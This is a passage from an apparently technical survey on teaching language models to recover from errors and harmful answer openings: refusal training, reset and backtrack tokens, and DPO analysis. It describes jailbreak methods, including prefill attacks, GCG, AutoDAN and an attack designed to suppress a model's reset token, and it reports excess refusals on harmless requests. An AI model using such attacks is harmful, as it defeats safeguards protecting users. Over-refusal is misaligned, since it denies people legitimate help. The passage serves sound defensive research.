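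The top row is the most relevant to safety training, which is often light fine-tuning of a finished model. At rank 4, training with the errors in the loss lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and masking them reduced the drop to 1.3 points. This is probably because a small update has enough capacity to learn the errors but not the more complicated skill of correcting them. Ye and colleagues' finding that masking is unnecessary therefore holds for pretraining and full fine-tuning, but not for small updates.

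Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found something similar with protein sequences. In *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, they inserted wrong amino acids into their training sequences, each followed by a "reflect" token and the right amino acid. Their models learned to correct themselves when this data was part of pretraining, but not from fine-tuning alone.

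Ordinary language models seem easier to teach. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. LoRA fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors and corrections reduced it by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced it by 89.3%.

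These results don't really contradict each other. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned models that had been pretrained without any corrections, whereas ordinary pretraining text contains at least some. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that models get better at pointing out planted errors as pretraining continues, and that some learn to correct them in a code-reasoning task. Light fine-tuning can probably strengthen a skill that a model already has, even if it can't create one. But Tsui's 76% concerns planted errors, and models may handle their own errors differently.

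### Planted errors and natural ones

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three small models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In 80% of the training examples, the reasoning was entirely correct. The other 20% contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They excluded the errors from the loss but included the recognition and the correction. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on correct reasoning only.

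Accuracy hardly changed on multiplication, with gains of less than five points over the clean twins. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about ten points and Gemma gained nothing.

To see why, Wu and colleagues cut off reasoning traces just after the first error and had the trained model continue. The errors were either planted, like those in training, or natural, meaning the clean twin had made them on its own. In Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen did best on multiplication, where it recognised all of the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones. But it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original error. Neither raising the temperature nor giving the recognition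 and correction steps more weight in the loss closed the gap.

The planted errors were realistic, at least in content. Wu and colleagues had modelled them on errors they saw in practice, such as forgetting to carry a digit. For each model, they then took 100 multiplication traces with natural errors and sampled 10,000 planted errors for each step that went wrong. At least one planted error matched the natural one token for token in 95.3% of the traces from Qwen, 99% from Gemma and 96% from Llama.

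The errors differed in where they fell. A planted error lands on a random step, usually one that the model would have got right. When the model reworks the step, it gets a different answer, and the mismatch reveals the error. A natural error falls on a step that is hard for the model, so reworking it may well produce the same wrong answer and no mismatch. This would also explain why Qwen repeated some errors right after writing that it had made a mistake.

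Wu and colleagues considered another explanation, that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. To test this, they added Sudoku, where checking a move takes only a glance at the rows, columns and boxes. Qwen was far worse at recognizing natural errors in Sudoku than in multiplication, so difficulty of checking can't be the only explanation.

The study does not report the entry rate, but its figures allow a rough estimate for Qwen on multiplication. The model trained without planted errors failed on 8% of problems and could not correct its errors, so its entry rate was about 8%. If the model trained with planted errors made errors as often but corrected 40% of them, it would fail on 4.8% of problems, an accuracy gain of 3.2 points. The actual gain was below five points, which is consistent with an unchanged entry rate but too imprecise to establish one.

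### When correction is learned, and whether errors come with it

Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both planted errors, but only Ye and colleagues got large gains in accuracy. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy on solutions that the models wrote unaided, so the gains were not limited to planted errors. The amount of training is one likely reason for the difference. Ye and colleagues pretrained their medium models on 100,000 batches of 512 sequences, while Wu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 10,000 batches of four examples.

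The type of error probably matters too. A model that names a quantity too early in iGSM can often detect the mistake as soon as it has written the name, and then name a different quantity. To correct a multiplication error, the model has to redo the calculation it got wrong. A planted error is useful for training if it leaves the model in much the same position as a real one, and naming a quantity too early seems to do that better than changing a digit at random.

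Ye and colleagues also tried a kind of planted error that was easier to produce, made by copying the name of a quantity from later in the solution. Some of these weren't errors, because the solver could already have computed the quantity. At a retry rate of 0.1, average accuracy still rose to 95.5%, but at 0.5 it fell to 74.6%, far below the model trained on error-free data. Masking the errors did not help (73.1%), so the drop probably didn't come from imitating them. The models may have learned to retract correct steps. Safety data could have the same fault if it teaches a model to back out of harmless openings.

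Training on planted errors can also teach a skill that works only when someone else supplies the error. *Pigeonholing* (2026) trained models to ignore wrong answers planted earlier in a conversation. Models trained this way with reinforcement learning were 43% more accurate, in relative terms, when such answers were present than models given the same training without planted errors. But they did not necessarily get better at correcting their own answers over several turns.

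The best evidence from longer reasoning on whether models imitate the errors comes from Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *First Try Matters*. For each of about 6,000 mathematics problems, they collected two reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B. One trace reached a wrong answer and later corrected it, while the other reached the right answer and only confirmed it. They then fine-tuned two other models on mixtures with 0% to 100% corrected traces.

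The mixture made almost no difference. The Llama model's final accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3%, and the chance that it followed a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 5% and 6%. The Qwen model's results varied just as little. Since neither final accuracy nor the correction rate changed much, the share of wrong first answers can't have changed much either. So training on thousands of corrected errors didn't teach these models to make errors or to correct them.

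In another experiment, Kang and colleagues varied how much checking followed the first answer in the training traces, while keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on the most checking had a final accuracy about four points higher than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and corrections for 0.3. So training on what comes after an answer can reduce errors in the answer itself. The same kind of generalisation in safety training would lower the rate at which models enter unsafe prefixes. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra checking exposes the model to more ways of solving each problem. If they are right, the benefit may not extend to safety data in which every recovery is the same short refusal.

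## Refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer

In chat, the simplest recovery data consists of the start of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. Qi and colleagues introduced this format in June 2024 and called it "safety recovery examples". The refusal can interrupt the answer mid-sentence, so the text is often incoherent, and people writing training data would be unlikely to produce it.

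### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Qi and colleagues designed these examples to fix what they call shallow safety alignment. They argue that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. On their 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

To see how deep the training went, they gave the chat model and its base version the same harmful answers. At each position t, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

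D(t) = Σ P_chat(v | x, h_<t) · log [P_chat(v | x, h_<t) / P_base(v | x, h_<t)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, x is the request, and h_<t is the harmful answer up to that position. D(t) is zero if the chat and base models make identical predictions. For both Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, D(t) was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, which means that once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

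Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. People don't write example answers that turn into refusals halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal has few bad openings to learn from, which weakens the pressure to learn recovery. The expected reward from the first section is 1 − e(1 − r), where e is the entry rate and r is the recovery rate. Raising r by one percentage point adds e/100 to the reward, which is only 0.0001 if e is 1%.

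### The training mixture

Qi and colleagues started from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained it further on 256 harmful requests. A jailbroken model supplied the harmful answers h, and Llama-2-7B-Chat itself wrote the refusals s. The loss was

0.2 × [−log P(s | x, h_≤k)] + 0.8 × [−log P(y′ | x′)],

where h_≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the original model's answer to it. The second term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless requests from drifting. The loss masks the harmful tokens.

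The number of harmful tokens before the refusal, k, is zero half the time and otherwise drawn uniformly at random from 1 to 100. The examples with k = 0 are ordinary refusals. Training on them directly affects how often the model starts a harmful answer, so they could account for any fall in that rate.

The k = 0 examples probably taught this model little, though. It had written the refusals itself and already gave them a high probability, so the examples mainly preserved its existing behaviour. They would matter much more for a model that starts out answering harmful requests.

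In a later version of the paper, Qi and colleagues varied both the maximum k and the share of examples with k = 0. These are the violation rates, in percent, by the number of harmful tokens planted at the start of the answer:

| Maximum k | Share with k = 0 | 0 tokens | 5 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | – | 0 | 42.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 3.0 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
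| 100 | 75% | 0 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 50% | 0 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

Recovery improved greatly, and some of the improvement carried over to harmful openings longer than any in training. But a model trained on openings of at most five tokens was nearly as vulnerable to 40-token openings as the original model. General ability declined slightly. In a comparison of answers to ordinary requests, the standard version's win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

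Some of the recovered answers were poor. *Saffron-1* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, shows examples in which the recovery-trained model keeps repeating the same phrases after a planted opening. Refusing partway through an answer also leaves the harmful opening in place, which the reset token in the next section addresses.

### Did harmful openings become rarer?

Only the column with no planted tokens bears on entry, and it was already at zero before training. It can't show a fall. The last row does come close to a clean test for a rise, because that model trained on recovery with no ordinary refusals in the mixture, and it still produced no violations on plain requests. (RECAP, a reinforcement-learning method covered later, varies the same share.)

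However, a model with zero violations may still begin some answers unsafely. Zero violations in 330 requests are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. If the model recovers from 97% of its own bad openings, it could begin 30% of its answers unsafely and stay within that limit. The scoring would also miss many bad openings, because GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a violation. An answer that started badly and then broke off could easily score below 5.

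Qi and colleagues report how often the original models opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize," but not how often the trained model still did, which would have been a simple check.

Two of their other tests used no planted prefix and had starting violation rates high enough for a drop to show. Against GCG, an automated attack on the prompt, the violation rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The other test sampled answers under 49 different settings and scored only the worst answer to each request, and its rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. If violations were independent and equally likely for every request, these last two rates would correspond to about 1.6% and 0.24% of individual answers. Both tests show that V fell when the model wrote the whole answer itself, but they can't separate a change in e from a change in r.

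Fine-tuning the models again on other data is more revealing, because it raises violation rates on plain requests well above zero. The next table gives these rates in percent. The last column shows a different method from the same paper, which uses no recovery examples and instead penalises large changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens.

| Later fine-tuning data | Original model | Recovery-trained model | Original model, first tokens protected |
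|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

If every violation passes through an unsafe prefix, the original model must have entered one at least 23.4% of the time after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries. To enter as often but end with only 2.1% violations, the recovery-trained model would have to recover at least 91% of the time. It recovered from about 95% of planted unsafe prefixes before this fine-tuning, so better recovery could explain the whole difference in violation rates.

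But recovery may not have survived the fine-tuning. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues took a Gemma-2-9B model with the same kind of recovery training and fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. Within 50 steps, its refusal rate after a 100-token harmful opening fell from 90% to 10%. If Llama-2 lost its ability to recover in the same way, the low violation rate must have come mostly from fewer bad openings. This is the best hint in the Qi experiments that the training reduced entry, but it is a weak one because the models and data differ, short openings are easier to recover from than 100-token ones, and the k = 0 refusals could be what kept entry low.

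Protecting the first tokens worked about as well as recovery training when models were later fine-tuned on harmless data, and far better when the data was harmful. This evidence suggests that preventing bad openings is the better choice for a developer worried about later fine-tuning.

### Refusal at every position

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, developed a more intensive version called decoupled refusal training, or DeRTa. They first counted where refusals occurred in Llama-3-70B-Instruct's answers to 800 attack prompts. The model refused within the first five tokens 441 times, and only two of the other 359 answers turned into refusals later. This confirms the shallow-alignment diagnosis with openings that the model wrote itself.

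The DeRTa loss has two terms:

−log P(s | x, h_<k) − Σ log P("sorry" | x, h_<t)

The first is a safety recovery example, with k drawn from anywhere in the harmful answer. The second trains the model to say "sorry" at every position t in that answer, so a 200-token answer provides 200 examples of refusing instead of one. No harmful text comes before the first position, so training there affects whether the model enters a harmful answer, while training at the other 199 positions affects whether it recovers from one.

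Yuan and colleagues exclude the harmful tokens from the loss so that the model does not learn a pattern of "intentionally generating harmful content first". Their ablation excludes these tokens in every condition, so it can't show how much the exclusion matters. The closest evidence is still the mathematics experiment of Ye and colleagues, where light fine-tuning did noticeably worse when the loss included the errors.

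The ablation does include a control that received ordinary refusal training, which Qi and colleagues lacked. It uses Llama-3-70B, starting from the base model, and six attacks in which the model writes the whole answer. The figures are violation rates in percent:

| Training | CodeAttack | CompletingAttack | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0 | 95.0 | 70.6 |
| With harmful openings | 88.0 | 25.0 | 47.3 |
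| With "sorry" at every position | 28.0 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| With both | 21.5 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

Recovery examples with a single switch to refusal did nothing against CodeAttack, while training at every position cut violations by two thirds.

Yuan and colleagues also report where the refusals began, which makes a rough estimate of entry possible. After ordinary training, 20% of the refusals in safe answers came later than the start. After DeRTa, 50% to 55% did. If every safe answer contains a refusal and these percentages hold across the six attacks, the answers divide up as follows:

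| | Ordinary refusals | DeRTa |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at the start | 24% | 41–46% |
| Starts otherwise, then refuses | 6% | 46–50% |
| Starts otherwise, ends in a violation | 71% | 9% |

The share of answers that did not start with a refusal fell from about 76% to between 54% and 59%. Among those answers, the share that ended safely rose from about 8% to 84% or 85%. Most of the improvement came from models turning back partway through an answer, but immediate refusals also became more common. There is no sign here that learning to recover made models more likely to start harmful answers.

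How much DeRTa reduced entry into unsafe prefixes depends on what counts as one. Yuan and colleagues also scored answers under a stricter rule that allows no harmful steps or information. DeRTa's results barely changed, because in almost all cases the model refused before giving any harmful step. Under this rule, the entry rate is close to the violation rate, so entry fell from at least 71% to around 9%. But this rule counts "Sure, here are the steps: Sorry …" as fully safe. Such an opening is already heading toward a violation, and if it counts as unsafe, entry fell much less.

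The model refused more often at the start partly because it had become too cautious. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 borderline examples to the training data brought this down to 18.0%, while the average violation rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. Excess caution therefore can't explain most of the safety gain. But the counts of where refusals begin come from the model trained without those examples, so the drop in how often harmful answers begin may be smaller in the model trained with them.

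### Recovery without retraining

Models may already have much of the skill that these methods try to teach. Any-depth alignment, which Zhang, Estornell and colleagues introduced in October 2025, intervenes while the model writes, without changing its weights. A short marker precedes each of a chat model's turns, and safety training has taught the model to refuse right after it. The method inserts this marker again partway through an answer, for instance every 100 tokens, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch. If a refusal appears there, the system returns it and ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards the branch and the answer continues.

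When 500 harmful tokens were planted, an unmodified Gemma-2-9B refused in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four test sets. The recovery-trained version refused in 47% to 61% of cases, and the unmodified model with the marker reinserted refused in 79% to 94%.

A second version skips the side branch. It uses a linear probe on the model's internal state at the inserted marker. The probe told harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, and refusals stayed near 100% even after 2,500 planted tokens. It worked for DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model too, which often failed to refuse when given the marker alone. That model's internal state evidently carried information about the harm that it did not act on. (The probe itself needs labelled training data, so its accuracy shows that the information is there, not that the model would use it unaided.)

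This method can't change how the model starts an answer, because it alters neither the weights nor the text before the first check. It still reduced the average success rate of four kinds of prompt attack on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%. So final violations can fall sharply even when the model starts harmful answers just as often, and this could also explain the falls that Qi and colleagues report.

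Zhang and colleagues also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the internal states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped right after the request and separated as the answer went on. Many of the harmful requests were adversarial, so the model may have had trouble recognising the harm until it began to answer. Yuan and colleagues similarly argue that a request alone may not contain enough information to decide whether to refuse.

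If that is right, better recognition of harmful text can lower the entry rate only so far. The model would still start some harmful answers to disguised requests unless it also refused harmless requests that look like them. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the overlap appears in a two-dimensional picture of the internal states, which can hide differences in the full states.

### Planted openings and newer models

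Llama-2 dates from 2023, so its exact rates are now mostly of historical interest, but the weakness persisted well after it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still describes most safety training as relying too heavily on the first few tokens. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening, although they classed it as having strong deep alignment.

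Results from 2026 are similar. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 produced harmful outputs 1.73% of the time without an attack and 59.62% of the time with an adversarial opening planted in its response. Planted openings also sharply increased harmful outputs from models reasoning in their slow-thinking mode. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found the same weakness across a wide range of recent open-weight models.

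DeepSeek's figures resemble those for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, with violations on very few plain requests but on more than half when the opening of the answer is prefilled. These results suggest that developers have made models much less likely to start unsafe answers, but have done far less to help them recover from unsafe openings. It is harder for outsiders to test whether the newest closed models do better, because Anthropic, for one, no longer lets users prefill answers from its recent models.

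## The reset token: letting a model discard what it has written

When a model trained by Zhang, Chi and colleagues writes a reset token, the serving software returns only the text after it. The model can still see the discarded text while it writes the new answer, which may help it write a safer one.

When the user sees no output until the end, a bad opening only adds a short wait. The reset token is therefore a natural place to check whether models write unsafe openings more often once they have learned to discard them.

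### The two training stages

Zhang and colleagues started from the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B because the chat versions had already been through heavy safety training. Their safety data came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired answers labeled with human preferences. They kept 1,367 pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and mixed in 12,260 pairs of ordinary conversation.

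For each safety pair, they cut the unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged the part before the cut as unsafe. If x is the request, h the unsafe opening and s the safe answer, the SFT loss is

−log P(reset, s | x, h) − log P(s | x).

The first term is the masked recovery loss with the reset token added, and the second is ordinary training on the safe answer.

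A DPO stage follows, with two kinds of safety pair:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Intended lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe opening, reset, safe answer | The full unsafe answer | Reset after an unsafe opening |
| The full safe answer | Start of the safe answer, reset, unsafe answer | Don't reset after a safe opening |

This training discourages needless resets only weakly, because the rejected answer both resets for no reason and then turns unsafe. A model can learn to prefer the chosen answer just by avoiding unsafe text after a reset. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair with safe text before and after the reset, which would isolate the needless reset, but they did not try it.

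### Why DPO is neutral about the opening

DPO minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Δ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than a frozen reference copy does. Call the rest of the unsafe answer c. For a pair that rewards resetting,

Δ = log P(h, reset, s | x) − log P(h, c | x) − (the same difference for the reference copy).

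The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so each logarithm splits at the end of h:

log P(h, reset, s | x) = log P(h | x) + log P(reset, s | x, h)

log P(h, c | x) = log P(h | x) + log P(c | x, h)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(h | x). The reference terms cancel in the same way, which leaves

Δ = log P(reset, s | x, h) − log P(c | x, h) − (the same difference for the reference copy).

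The probability of the unsafe opening no longer appears in the loss, so the loss doesn't push the entry rate up or down. Ordinary safety DPO compares a refusal with a harmful answer that usually differs from it within the first few words, so it pushes directly against harmful openings. For the models trained to reset, only the second SFT term pushed against harmful openings, because their DPO safety pairs did not.

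The entry rate can still change through the shared weights. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) gives a formula for this side effect. After a small training step of size η, the log-probability of token i changes by approximately

ηβσ(−βΔ) φᵢ · g,

where φᵢ is the gradient of that token's log-probability and g is the gradient of Δ. Cancellation removes the opening's own gradients from g. But the dot product is zero only if the update happens to be perpendicular to φᵢ, and there is no reason to expect that.

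The side effect can be large when the two answers share a lot of text. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses pairs that differ only in their last token, in a model where only the final layer learns. The longer the shared text, the more likely both answers are to become more probable together or less probable together. In that setting, this means the probability of the shared text has changed.

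The DPO loss doesn't determine whether the preferred answer becomes more or less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability shifted from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They attribute this to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations, and removing those pairs largely fixed the problem. In reset training, though, the preferred answer begins with unsafe text, so a fall in its probability could mean fewer unsafe openings.

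Two common changes to DPO would break the neutrality. Some versions add an SFT term on the preferred answer. Because that answer begins with the unsafe opening h, this term would train the model to write such openings unless h is masked. Other versions divide each answer's log-probability by its length, which gives the opening a weight of 1/(preferred length) − 1/(rejected length). If the preferred answer has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the weight is 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015, and a positive weight makes the unsafe opening more likely. The weight would usually be positive, since refusals tend to be shorter than harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by using standard DPO, but a developer who used their data with a different loss might not.

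### Violations and resets

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 1,033 prompts from four safety benchmarks, using greedy decoding. Llama Guard 2, which had also selected the training data, judged the answers. The figures are percentages of prompts:

| Training | Gemma violations | Gemma resets | Llama violations | Llama resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 10.6 | – | 5.3 | – |
| SFT with resets | 9.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
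| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 10.8 | – | 5.2 | – |
| SFT and DPO with resets | 6.1 | 60.6 | 1.5 | 49.9 |

(The abstract that Zhang and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 says that violations by Llama fell from 6.1% to 1.5%. The results table of the same version gives 5.2% or 5.3% for the ordinary Llama models, and 6.1% only for Gemma with resets. The fall for Llama is therefore about three and a half times, not four.)

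Ordinary DPO hardly changed the violation rate of either model, so losing its direct push against harmful openings probably cost the reset models little.

The results after SFT allow a fairly tight estimate of how often the models began unsafely. If they rarely turned back without using the token, nearly every unsafe opening led to either a violation or a reset, so the entry rate lies between the violation rate and the sum of the violation and reset rates. That range is 4.8% to 5.0% for Llama, compared with about 5.3% after ordinary SFT, and 9.0% to 11.4% for Gemma, compared with 10.6%. SFT with a masked opening therefore seems to have left the entry rate about the same.

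It also taught the models little about recovering from their own unsafe openings. The Llama model reset 66.7% of the time after a planted opening, but on plain requests it reset after at most 4% of its own unsafe openings (0.2 out of 5.0). Gemma's figures were 56.7% and at most 21%. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in arithmetic and Sudoku. The reason may be similar, with the model starting badly on exactly those requests whose harm it fails to recognise.

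After DPO, the same calculation puts Llama's entry rate anywhere between 1.5% and 51.4%, which is too wide to be useful.

### False alarms or careless starts?

The DPO-trained Llama model reset on half of the prompts, while its ordinary counterpart gave unsafe responses to only about one in twenty. Zhang and colleagues infer that many of the resets are false alarms, in which the model discards a safe opening. The other possibility is licensed error, in which the model writes unsafe openings more often because it can discard them.

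Their printed examples support both readings. In one, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, calls the request a serious crime, resets, and declines again. In another, it suggests the user might write the tutorial instead, then resets and refuses. Zhang and colleagues present the second as a correct reset after an unsafe opening, but the discarded text contains nothing harmful.

A third example looks more like carelessness, but it doesn't show that reset training made a bad start more likely. Asked for a manifesto urging workers to violence, the reset-trained model writes "Sure," then resets and asks what the user wants, in a non-violent way. The ordinary model also starts by agreeing, with "Certainly!", and goes on to write the manifesto.

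Measurements of generation speed suggest that many resets were false alarms. On the safety prompts, resets delayed the first usable word by an average of one second and cut the rate of usable output by about 12%. If discarded text accounts for most of that loss, the typical discarded opening was much longer than "Sure,". Zhang and colleagues then made the model less likely to produce the token by subtracting 5 from its logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability). This removed most of the delay and left safety about the same, so many of the resets it prevented can't have been stopping violations.

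The ordinary model's violation rate is also only a lower limit on its entry rate. Some of the test prompts are mild, such as a request to explain why Americans are better than other people. A model could agree to answer and then write something that Llama Guard 2 accepts. Part of the gap between 5% and 50% may therefore come from doubtful openings that both models write but only the reset model discards.

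### Blocking the reset

Zhang and colleagues also made resets much less likely by subtracting up to 20 from the reset token's logit. A bias of −20 divides the odds of a reset by about 500 million. They did this to study the trade-off between safety and speed, but it is also the closest thing in the paper to removing recovery while keeping the rest of the model's behavior. Under greedy decoding, the bias leaves each answer unchanged up to the point where the model would have reset.

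At −20, Llama's violation rate doubled, to roughly 3%. That is still below the 5.2% of the model with ordinary training.

If carelessness explained the resets, blocking the token should have increased violations far more than it did. In the prefilling test, the ordinary Llama model gave a harmful answer after 85.0% of planted openings. If the reset model had started half its answers that badly and gone on to give harmful answers at the same rate, blocking the token would have produced violations on about 42% of prompts. The actual figure was about 3%, which suggests that nearly all the discarded openings would have led to safe answers. This is fairly strong evidence against licensed error, at least for openings that commit the model to a harmful answer.

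This result is weaker evidence about openings like "Sure,". Training also taught the model to write refusals after unsafe text, and it may still do so when the token is blocked. If the model entered unsafe prefixes 50% of the time but had a violation rate of only 3%, it would have to recover without the token in 94% of those cases. That is hard to believe after several sentences of instructions, but quite possible after a single word of agreement.

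The comparison with the ordinary model is also imprecise, because it rests on about 31 violations against 54 for one model, and the 31 comes from a statement that violations doubled. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many resets remained at −20. The lower rate could mean that the model now starts fewer harmful answers, or refuses more often in plain words after starting one.

Counting how many of the discarded openings were unsafe would settle most of this. The openings are easy to save, and Llama Guard 2 could have judged them as it judged the training prefixes. Neither the first version of the paper nor the published one reports such a count.

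### Repeated sampling and attacks

Sampling at temperature 1 gives the models more mistakes to recover from. A single sampled answer gave these violation rates, in percent:

| | Greedy decoding | Temperature 1 | Worst of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 5.2 | 14.4 | 66 |
| Llama, with resets | 1.5 | 2.8 | 16 |
| Gemma, ordinary | 10.8 | 25.2 | over 80 |
| Gemma, with resets | 6.1 | 7.6 | 39 |

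(The last column counts a prompt as a violation if any of ten samples was unsafe.)

The models wrote these openings themselves, so any recovery here is from their own mistakes. If the reset models started unsafe answers at least as often as the ordinary models finished them, the Llama reset model recovered at least 81% of the time and the Gemma one at least 70%. But the reset models could also have started fewer unsafe answers, and their recovery rates may then be lower. Repeating the blocking test at temperature 1 would have helped to show which was the case.

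A reset also works better than trying again. Zhang and colleagues let the ordinary models answer a second time whenever the first answer was unsafe, and those models still produced violations more often than the reset models did with one answer. If the two attempts had been independent, Llama's rate would have fallen from 14.4% to about 2%, lower than the reset model's 2.8%. Evidently the violations cluster on certain requests, where a second attempt also tends to fail. After a reset, the model can see what it just wrote, and it has been trained to follow the token with a safe answer.

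The new answer is less reliable under attack. The Llama model still reset in 84.5% of runs under AutoDAN, but 37.0% of the attacks succeeded. These figures add up to 121.5%, so if they count the same runs, the model reset and then gave a harmful answer in at least 21.5% of them. The reset rate can therefore overstate the recovery rate r.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack against resetting. It searches for a string that, when added to the request, makes the model comply while keeping the probability of a reset low at every token. Compared with GCG, the standard attack it builds on, it cut Llama's reset rate from 69.0% to 36.5% but raised the success rate only slightly, from 16.5% to 21.0%. For Gemma, resets fell from 53.0% to 34.5%, and the success rate also fell, from 32.0% to 27.5%. Much as in the blocking test, fewer resets did not lead to many more violations, though this attack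 also changes the openings.

### Deleting only the unsafe passage

*BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models to replace only the harmful part of an answer, since throwing away the whole answer makes little sense if a single sentence is the problem. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 128,000 training examples, each with a question, an answer that starts normally but turns harmful, and a safe replacement for the harmful passage. After such a passage, the trained model writes a backtrack token, copies out the passage, writes a replace token and then gives the safe version.

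The loss excludes the harmful passage where it first appears but includes the model's later copy of it. The model is therefore trained to write harmful text, though only after a backtrack token and with the original in context. Copying text already in context is a different skill from producing it unprompted, so this training may well have little effect on how often the model starts writing harmful text. Sel and colleagues didn't test this by masking the copy from the loss.

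The paper's main tests planted the start of a harmful passage in the model's answer. On the paper's own benchmark, instruction-tuned models continued harmfully in 52% to 69% of cases, and BSAFE models in 6% to 9%. These tests can't measure how often a model starts a harmful passage itself, because the passage is already there. The one experiment without planted text measured violations in the final answer after further fine-tuning on harmful examples. The paper never reports how often a BSAFE model writes a harmful passage and then replaces it.

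Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, dropped the copying. Their model names the type of violation and then writes a command to delete the last X tokens. For the SFT data, they took safe answers from the model itself and inserted a violation at a random point where it fitted the text. The target is the delete command followed by the rest of the original answer, so the loss never trains the model to write the planted violation. (As written, the formula for the training input even omits the violation, which would teach the model to delete safe text. Elsewhere the paper describes this kind of data as masked, so the violation was probably in the context.)

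Reinforcement learning then works on the model's own answers. A second language model acts as a critic, checks each answer for violations, and assigns a reward:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a clean answer | +1 |
| Writes a violation, deletes it and continues well | +1 |
| Writes a violation, deletes it and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was not a violation | −0.5 |
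| Leaves a violation in place | −1 |

This reward could easily permit violations, since a corrected violation receives the same reward as a clean answer. Each violation lowers the reward by 2 points for a model that never corrects itself, but by only about 0.1 on average for one that successfully corrects 94% of its violations. Because needless deletion is penalized, a model that habitually deletes text can raise its reward either by dropping the habit or by writing a violation before it deletes.

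The paper mentions a possible extra penalty for answers that reproduce violations from the SFT data, which would discourage at least those violations. It describes several ways of applying the penalty but doesn't make clear which one the experiments used.

On harmful requests with no planted text, the final model produced violations in 1% to 2% of cases, depending on its size and family. The rate was 24% to 28% for instruction-tuned models and 22% to 25% for models trained with a similar reward but no backtracking. SFT alone lowered the rate only to 14% to 17%, compared with 3% to 6% when harmful text was planted. As with the reset token, SFT on planted violations taught the model to recover from planted text much better than from its own violations.

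Sel and colleagues then prevented the final model from writing any backtracking tokens. This is cleaner than a logit bias, because the tokens become impossible rather than just unlikely. The two blocking tests compare as follows, in percent of answers with a violation:

| | Before recovery training | Recovery tokens blocked | Recovery tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset token, Llama-3-8B | 5.2 | about 3 | 1.5 |
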